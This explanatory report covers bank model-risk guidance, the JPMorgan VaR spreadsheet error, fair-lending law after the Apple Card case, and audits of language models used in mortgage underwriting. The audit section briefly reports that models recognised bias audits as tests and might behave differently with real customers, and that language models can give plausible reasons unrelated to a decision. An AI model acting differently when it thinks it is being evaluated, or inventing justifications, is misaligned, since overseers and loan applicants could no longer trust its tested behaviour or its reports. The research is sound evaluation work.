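The guidance was based on the principle of effective challenge, which it said depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a model's launch has a reason to approve it, and one who doesn't understand the mathematics will miss the model's faults. Influence is the easiest to overlook. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error understood it and wanted to fix it, but could not overrule the chairman.

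### Comparing predicted and actual defaults

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated default probability is above 10% and makes 10,000 one-year loans. After a year, a validator groups the loans by score band and counts the defaults.

| Average predicted default rate | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
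| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 33 | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 96 | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 118 | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| 7% | 1,200 | 84 | 120 | 10.0% | 4.1 |
| 9% | 800 | 72 | 112 | 14.0% | 4.9 |

The last column shows whether chance could explain the gap. If n borrowers each default independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(np(1 − p)). For the riskiest band that is √(800 × 0.09 × 0.91), or 8.1, so 40 extra defaults are 4.9 standard deviations. If the bank's policy is to act on any gap above three standard deviations, it applies to the two riskiest bands.

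The default rate still rises from each band to the next, so the model ranks borrowers correctly. The lender needs to recalibrate it, which changes the probabilities but keeps the ranking, rather than build a new one. Multiplying every probability by the same number would not work well. There were 1.27 times as many defaults as predicted (479 instead of 376), but raising the predicted 9% by that factor gives only 11.5%, far below the actual 14%. The validator would recommend a larger correction for the riskier bands.

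If the lender earns $800 on each repaid loan and loses $6,400 on each default, it expected to make $152 per loan on average in the riskiest band. At a 14% default rate, it instead loses an average of $208 per loan, or about $166,000 on all 800 loans. After recalibration, it would refuse these applicants.

The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession or a factory closure can cause many to default together. A validator would therefore check whether other lenders also had unexpected defaults before blaming the model. The table doesn't cover applicants the lender refused, or show whether the model treats different groups fairly, which requires separate tests.

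### JPMorgan's London Whale losses

The guidance faced a hard test at JPMorgan Chase within a year. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small CIO team in London also traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. In the first three months of 2012 the team's net position grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, and other traders nicknamed one of its members the London Whale. The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The main accounts are the bank's task force report of January 2013 and the March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

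The bank set a limit on the CIO's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million, which the bank temporarily raised to $140 million. The CIO was already working on a new VaR model that it expected to produce lower figures, and its staff pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve it quickly. The reviewers approved it at the end of January, and the CIO's reported VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their risk.

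The model's developer had never built a VaR model. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. The reviewers knew about the manual work and approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate it, but it never did. They also accepted very limited back-testing because the CIO lacked the data for more.

One spreadsheet contained a wrong formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, it subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the difference by their sum, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct change is 0.2/1.1, or 18.2%, but the spreadsheet gives 0.2/2.2, or 9.1%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every change and therefore the estimated volatility. In a simple VaR model with normally distributed returns,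 VaR is 1.645 times the daily volatility, so halving a volatility of $80 million reduces VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

The bank's task force did not attribute the whole drop to the formula, although the numbers match closely. It could not tell whether the error affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in correlations would have offset some of the effect. The CIO had also expected the new method to give lower figures even if the formula had been correct. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

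Any of the three parts of validation could have helped. Working out one rate change by hand would have exposed the faulty formula, and more back-testing might have raised doubts about a VaR that had halved while the position was growing. JPMorgan had a model review group outside the CIO with the expertise to find such errors. But the task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO made the reviewers hurry, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws. The reviewers either lacked the influence that the guidance describes or did not use it.

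A correct model might not have prevented the losses, though, because the bank was ignoring several other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Another risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual total, and a CIO risk officer dismissed it as "garbage". If the VaR figure had stayed at $132 million, managers might have raised the limit again.

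The OCC received reports of the limit breaches and of the new model but did not follow them up at the time. Regulators in the United States and Britain later fined the bank more than $1 billion, and the OCC found, among other things, that the bank had developed and implemented models poorly.

### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, contains the text the three agencies agreed on. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, introduces it to national banks. The guidance keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation and the inventory, although the agencies now describe the inventory as "common industry practice".

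The definition of a model is now narrower. A method must be complex and use statistical, economic or financial theory to estimate a quantity. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software without such theory. JPMorgan's VaR model ran on spreadsheets but would still count because it applied statistical theory. But a bank that listed each spreadsheet separately might treat the one with the wrong formula as simple arithmetic and leave it out.

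The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year.

Larger banks also have more freedom over timing, because the frequency of validation now depends on the model. A bank may even start using a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. If so, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Early use makes sense for a lender whose model for predicting defaults stops working in a sudden recession. However, JPMorgan's traders also thought their need was urgent when they wanted a lower risk figure.

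A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance, but examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. This is a smaller change than it appears, because an OCC regulation adopted in 2021 already prevented examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. SR 11-7 was therefore optional in principle for its last five years, though examiners would have questioned a bank that ignored it.

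The most important change for AI is in a footnote, where the agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so a bank should still validate a credit score that uses gradient boosting.

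Many lending systems will combine language models with conventional credit models. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income from payslips and passes it to a gradient-boosted credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. If the language model mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, the credit model will work correctly but base its score on the wrong income. A validator who tests the credit model on clean historical data will miss this error. Monitoring the incomes that reach the credit model would be more useful, and the guidance leaves banks free to do that.

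### Should the agencies have excluded generative AI?

The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed it for making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article itself says that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models, but that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects.

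There are good technical reasons for this view. A bank can compare a default model's prediction of 9% with the share of borrowers who default, but a summary of a company's accounts has no single correct version to compare it with. The same request can also produce different text on different days. A supplier may update the language model at any time, so the bank may have validated a version it no longer uses. Fully validating an AI assistant that drafts office emails would waste money under any rules.

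But none of these reasons applies to every use of a language model. If a bank uses one to estimate default probabilities, it can fill in the same table of predicted and actual defaults as for any other model. The footnote excludes the technology regardless of how the bank uses it. Excluding only low-risk uses would have addressed most of the complaints about cost while keeping credit decisions in scope.

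American Banker similarly criticizes the agencies for removing a framework that did not fit without replacing it. Examiners will still ask questions about these systems, and banks cannot know in advance which answers will satisfy them. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and infers that the guidance carried full supervisory force whatever its label. That inference goes too far, because the Act's definition of a rule can include non-binding policy statements and mainly determines what agencies must submit to Congress. The argument that the guidance had force in practice is stronger, because banks tend to follow what they think examiners want.

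Much therefore depends on whether banks control generative AI properly without an outside standard. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* urges them to build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote". Well-run banks probably will, because a bad loan costs the same whichever kind of model recommended it. But in the British survey far more firms had AI policies than ongoing monitoring, so even banks that intend to control generative AI may not monitor it.

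Other policy changes have left American examiners with less leverage over banks that fall behind. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A weak control over an AI agent may not look like a material financial risk until it has caused a loss. Citigroup, for example, had no limit on the value of a whole basket, which cost it almost nothing before causing a $48 million loss in one day.

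In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted in May that the request was still only planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. Once they publish it, they would still have to collect the answers before proposing anything, so interagency guidance on AI agents is unlikely to arrive soon.

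### The examiners' framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business, including credit decisions, payments and market activities. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out. AI helped prepare the framework, and the OCC says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

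The OCC's main idea is that stronger controls may be appropriate where an AI agent's failure or misuse would do more harm. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, its level of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far the bank has handed over the power to decide and act. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. The accident at Knight Capital, which involved no AI, supports this view.

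This approach does not fit neatly with the April guidance, which starts from the type of technology. A simple rule-based program can fall outside the definition of a model and still be one of the riskiest systems in the bank, so a bank that relied only on its model inventory could miss it. The two documents do not contradict each other, because they have different purposes.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as data governance, testing and cybersecurity, into six pillars. The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that approves personal loans.

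| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may approve loans of up to $20,000 but may not change interest rates |
| Risk | What would happen if it were wrong | The bank makes bad loans and turns away good applicants |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Separate software blocks any loan above $20,000 |
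| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named executive receives daily approval figures |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Loan officers can take over on the same day |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Auditors submit test applications with known answers |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that could affect a use's classification, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, what the system is allowed to do and which other systems depend on it. The law firm also explains that human-on-the-loop oversight requires the "practical ability to intervene" as well as the authority. Citigroup's monitoring desk would not have met that requirement in May 2022, because its staff did not realise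 their own firm was causing the alerts.

The OCC's framework is not binding. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not decide separately how much AI risk they will accept. Bank lawyers will surely still read a published list of what examiners may ask about, and Morrison Foerster recommends it to clients as a guide to the OCC's thinking. The framework may therefore influence cautious banks quite a lot. It will have less effect on careless banks, because an examiner who finds a problem must still connect it to a broken law or an unsafe practice.

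### A memo writer and a loan approver

The OCC included an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank might run two agents on the same language model. One drafts credit memos, which summarise an applicant's finances for a loan officer. The other approves or refuses personal loans by itself.

The memo writer belongs in a fairly low tier. It can read files and write documents but cannot lend money, and the loan officer can correct a mistake before it does harm. The loan approver belongs at or near the top. It commits the bank's money, cannot easily take back a loan once the borrower has spent it, and makes decisions that matter greatly to applicants. The law also requires the bank to be able to give specific reasons when the system refuses a loan.

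The memo writer's low tier, however, depends on loan officers catching its mistakes. Suppose it drafts 300 memos a day and 1% contain a serious mistake, such as a missing debt. That makes 750 bad memos in a year of 250 working days. If officers catch 80% of them, 150 get through. If they have come to trust the agent and catch only 20%, 600 get through, and the agent is in effect making many of the decisions. The bank could measure the catch rate by planting mistakes in test memos. If the rate is low, the bank should move the agent to a higher tier, even though its permissions have not changed.

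Checking every decision would defeat the purpose of the loan approver, so the bank would have to rely on limits and monitoring. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a day and the loan approver normally approves 400 of them. After a software update, it approves another 100 applicants a day, whose true default probability is 20%. With the same profit of $800 and loss of $6,400 as before, the bank loses an average of $640 on each extra loan, or $64,000 a day. If staff rely on missed payments to reveal the pattern and notice it after 60 working days, the expected loss is about $3.8 million.

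Counting approvals would reveal the problem much sooner. If the bank normally approves 20% of 2,000 independent applications a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 18. A jump from 400 to 500 approvals is more than five standard deviations, and a simple alarm would catch it on the first day. The alarm would miss a fault that approved 100 bad applicants and refused 100 good ones, so the bank should also send the agent test applications every day and have people review a random sample of its decisions.

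### State examiners, Britain and Asia

State governments supervise about 79% of American banks, usually alongside a federal agency. Most of these banks fall below the $30 billion threshold, and Bulletin 2026-54 is not for their examiners. In September 2026 the state regulators' association published its own guide, with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Small banks often buy their AI from outside suppliers, so they may learn more from the list of documents than from general principles. American Banker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), published nine days later, argues that examiners already have usable tools.

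Britain has stayed closer to SR 11-7's approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The Authority tells them to put a senior manager in charge of model risk, rank models by risk and have them independently validated. SS1/23's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can include a language model that writes credit memos. The statement also extends relevant controls to complex rule-based systems that affect important decisions, even if they are not models. The American guidance covers neither kind of system.

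The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. They cover AI, including generative AI and agents, at all financial institutions. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The reliance rating resembles the OCC's transfer of agency, but Singapore wrote its proposals for firms rather than for examiners, as the OCC did.

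The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has been more specific about human approval. In August 2024 it told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. This is easier to check than a general duty to match controls to risk, and it limits the damage while a bank is still learning how a system fails, but the bank must eventually decide when the early stage is over.

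## The Apple Card investigation and American fair-lending law

A credit model can predict defaults accurately and still put women or minorities at an unfair disadvantage. The main US law on the subject is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. It first banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and since 1976 it has also covered race, religion, national origin and age, among other things. The best-known dispute over sex discrimination by a credit algorithm concerned the Apple Card and began on Twitter in November 2019.

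### The complaints and the investigation

Apple launched its credit card, the Apple Card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs was the lender and decided which applicants to accept and how much each could borrow. On 7 November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. Customer service staff could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, although the couple had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Within days Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

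The main account of the investigation is the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It looked for both disparate treatment, which is the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

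For the data the department used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. A simple version for credit limits would be:

limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + e × debts

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If b were −$2,000, women would get $2,000 less than men with the same score, income and debts. The department did not publish its equation or its estimates, but it concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and each time the bank pointed to lawful factors such as debts, income or missed payments. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either type.

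This is good evidence that Goldman did not treat women differently from men with the same credit record. It is weaker evidence on disparate impact, because a regression that holds credit scores constant cannot detect a disadvantage that results from differences in those scores. The department did not publish approval rates or average limits by sex, so outsiders cannot tell how large the overall gap was.

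The department did criticise Goldman and Apple over transparency and customer service. New cardholders had to wait six months to appeal against their credit limit, and the bank seemed unprepared for a complex model to produce results that surprised people. Goldman dropped the waiting period after the complaints. In June 2020 the two companies also started a programme that gave some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as reducing card debt, that would lead to approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 of them had got a card.

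### Why spouses can get different limits

Lenders assess the person who applies, but many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Repaying a mortgage on time improves only the credit record of the person who signed for it, even if both spouses paid.

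The Apple Card made these differences more visible because it did not allow authorised users, people who may spend on somebody else's account. Most card companies let a couple share one limit, but with the Apple Card each spouse had to apply separately, so couples could compare the results.

None of this explains why one spouse's limit was 20 times the other's. The application form asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's, so spouses who filled it in the same way should have had similar incomes on paper. Goldman's decision to match the limits suggests either that it could accept the extra risk or that it wanted the publicity to end.

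### Why leaving sex out does not make a model fair

Goldman said its model did not use sex, and the department found that the bank had a programme for checking this. But other inputs can carry much of the same information. If husbands are named on mortgages more often than wives, a model that gives higher scores to applicants with a mortgage record will favour men even if it has no data on sex.

The records can also be lopsided. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, do not typically report repayments to credit bureaux, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. A customer who repays nine loans and misses the tenth may have only the missed one on file. The department noted that people with little access to mainstream banks are disproportionately from minority communities, so this harms those communities more. A new model trained on old lending data can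 reproduce such distortions.

Removing sex from a model can hurt the group this is supposed to protect. Suppose that half the applicants with short credit histories are women, and that 6% of these women and 10% of the men would default. A model that can't distinguish the women from the men estimates an 8% risk of default for them all. If the lender's cut-off is 7%, it refuses all of them, including women who would have been profitable customers. The lender can't lawfully fix this by adding sex to the model, so it has to find another input, perhaps rent payments, that identifies the reliable borrowers.

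### How a lender explains a refusal

ECOA requires lenders to send adverse action notices. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally send the notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and the notice must state the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not enough. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

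A lender that uses a machine-learning model can draw the reasons from Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs. Suppose the average applicant has a default probability of 6% and the cut-off is 10%. The model gives 8% to an applicant whose only departure from the average is a short credit history, 7% to one whose only departure is high card balances, and 12% to one with both. The lender adds the two problems in each possible order and averages the effect of each. A short history adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. High balances add 1 or 4 points, so their share is 2.5. The lender then converts the largest shares into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of credit history".

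These reasons are accurate, but they are poor advice. Paying off the cards would reduce the 12% to 8%, because the balances matter more when the history is short. An applicant who knew the shares might expect it to fall only to 9.5%.

The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Under Regulation B's commentary, the lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The table shows both comparisons for a simple points system with a pass mark of 200.

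| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 70 | 45 |
| Card balances | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| Income | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 175 | 225 | 200 |

The main reason for the rejection is credit history when the applicant is compared with all applicants, with a gap of 30 points. It changes to card balances, with a gap of 20 points, when the comparison is with applicants who barely passed. The lender can lawfully give either reason, but the second comparison is more useful to an applicant who wants to be accepted next time.

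Overlapping inputs can also keep the main cause of a decision off the list of four reasons. If a model uses five measures of card debt, each may account for too small a share of the decision to be listed, even when debt was the main cause. Grouping related inputs before ranking them avoids this. Language models can also write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A lender can check a reason by changing the input it names and running the application again.

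The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how lenders that use algorithms must explain their decisions. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender lowered somebody's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when they use algorithms.

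A notice would not have resolved the Apple Card complaints that started the affair. As the New York State Department of Financial Services pointed out, the law requires an explanation for a refusal but not for a low limit, and both wives had been offered cards. (European law takes a broader approach to explaining automated decisions.)

### Testing a model for disparate impact

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a loan, and a lender's model approves 480 women and 640 men. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.48/0.64, or 0.75. Analysts often examine a model more closely when this ratio is below 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on hiring. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, since the difference of 16 percentage points is about seven times its standard error.

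A low ratio does not by itself prove a violation. In a disparate-impact case, the lender can reply that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The other side can still win by showing that a different model would meet the same need with a smaller gap. To look for one, an analyst trains several hundred versions with different inputs and settings, tests them on loans that were not in the training data, and compares the results. Three of them might look like this, with the same profit of $800 per repaid loan and loss of $6,400 per default as before:

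| Model | Women approved | Men approved | Ratio | Expected defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 480 | 640 | 0.75 | 56 | $492,800 |
| B | 540 | 600 | 0.90 | 57 | $501,600 |
| C | 590 | 610 | 0.97 | 84 | $355,200 |

Models A and B both have a default rate of 5%, so the lender would struggle to justify keeping A. Model C has the smallest gap but costs the lender more than a quarter of its profit, so the lender could reasonably reject it.

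In a real search, B's 57 defaults would be partly a guess, because B would approve some people whom A refused. When an analyst compares hundreds of versions, one may look fair by luck, so the analyst should test the chosen version again on new data. Card companies generally may not ask applicants their race or sex, so analysts have to estimate these from names and addresses.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, raises a legal objection in its lawsuit against New Jersey. It argues that the state's new disparate-impact rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The objection has some merit, because the analyst looks at group results when choosing a model. But model B would have no data on any applicant's sex or race and would apply the same formula to everyone. That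 is quite different from giving one group a lower cut-off, which would be disparate treatment.

### The law at the end of 2026

Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", from 1977 until 21 July 2026, when a CFPB rule removing it took effect. The bureau had published the rule on 22 April. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it points out that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of a practice, but that ECOA has no such wording. The Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims. The bureau also cites an executive order of April 2025 directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

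The main argument on the other side comes from Congress. In its report on the 1976 amendments, the Senate committee said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and it cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case as a guide. The old regulation relied entirely on reports like this one. How much weight a court gives them will depend on how far it will look beyond the text of the Act, and the current Supreme Court usually relies on the text alone.

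Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington in May. The other plaintiffs include BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to lenders, and SolasAI, which develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Such businesses could lose customers if lenders stop testing for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime and that written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the other suit in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*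 (Rouzer, 2026). Both suits also contest new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

The delay matters because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender that stops testing now therefore has a defence under ECOA for the period when the rule was in force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants can still bring them, but that Act does not help people applying for credit cards or student loans.

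States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Two people with the same income and a perfect repayment record could get different scores if their colleges had different default rates. The state also alleged that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, automatically refused certain immigrants, and sent notices that did not give accurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models regularly, write policies for them and report to the state.

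A national lender therefore still has good reasons to run the tests, though a lender that operates only in states without such rules has far fewer. Federal examiners are less likely to ask for the results.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Lenders do not yet routinely use language models to decide on loans, and these models usually predict defaults from tables of figures less well than conventional models do. Researchers have nevertheless tested how language models would treat applicants of different races, usually by giving a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's race, or in a name that suggests it, and comparing the answers.

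An influential early study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), varied the race and credit score on real loan applications and asked several commercial models whether to approve each loan and at what rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them more. According to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, with OpenAI's GPT-4 a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions greatly reduced the gaps.

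GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more generations of models and still found racial gaps, which were largest for risky loans. Simple changes to the instructions again reduced them with little downside.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models with downloadable weights, using prompts that stated each applicant's race. When the prompt contained few financial details, three of the five produced a gap in interest rates at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points (13.1 basis points) that an earlier study had found in real American mortgages. A gap of that size adds about $390 in interest in the first year of a $300,000 loan.

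Newer audits that use names instead of stating race have found almost no racial gap. Two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same finances but different names, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. Their paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), reports that Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other open models also showed no gap.

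One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, had produced a large gap in interest rates in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. That paper's test differed from Tripathy and Buckmann's in at least two ways, since it stated the applicant's race and asked for a rate, while theirs used names and asked for a yes or no. A lender should therefore test a language model on the exact prompt and decision it plans to use. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that racial associations remain inside the models and can affect decisions under other conditions, so a lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions or retrains the model.

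The largest of these audits covered hiring and medical triage as well as lending. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models and made 36 comparisons planned in advance. With a 5% threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no gap remained significant. They also planted artificial gaps in the data to confirm that their method could find them. However, the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as a test, and they may behave differently with real customers. The order of the candidates mattered as much as any demographic effect, so a lender that asks a model to rank applicants side by side should shuffle them.

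The audits suggest that newer models rarely penalise applicants for their names when everything else is equal. This method tests for disparate treatment but can't detect disparate impact, because both applicants in each pair have the same income and credit score, and in real life those differ between groups.

### Have algorithms widened access to credit?

An algorithm is best judged against the loan officers and older scores it replaces. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. It may not have caused these differences, because lenders that automate may also differ in other ways.

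Replacing loan officers with software may only modestly narrow the racial gap in mortgage refusals, because loan officers' bias now seems to cause little of it. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated systems that do not know applicants' race. Those systems also recommended approval less often for minority applicants, because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the property's value. Such risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals, leaving one or two percentage points, and risk factors missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of that remainder.

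Better data on people with short credit histories might do more. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart, an online lender whose model also considered education and employment. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower, and approvals rose in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The results are promising, but Upstart ran the comparison itself, under an agreement with the bureau.

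Extra data do not always improve lending decisions. After launching the Apple Card, Goldman reconsidered some applicants with little or no credit history if they let it see their past purchases of Apple devices. Those it approved got credit limits of up to $2,500. Goldman ended the experiment when it found that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate.

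## The SCHUFA ruling and the EU AI Act on credit scoring

When software turns down a loan application in the European Union, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review the decision, which American fair-lending law does not require. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that Article 22 can cover a credit bureau's score as well as a lender's refusal, and in 2025 it described the explanation that firms must give the applicant. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will add rules on how firms build and supervise credit-scoring systems.

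### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that software makes entirely by itself, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

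Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Firms also face strict limits on using sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. These rules do not give anyone a right to a loan, and a bank that reviews a refusal may confirm it.

### When a bureau's score is the decision

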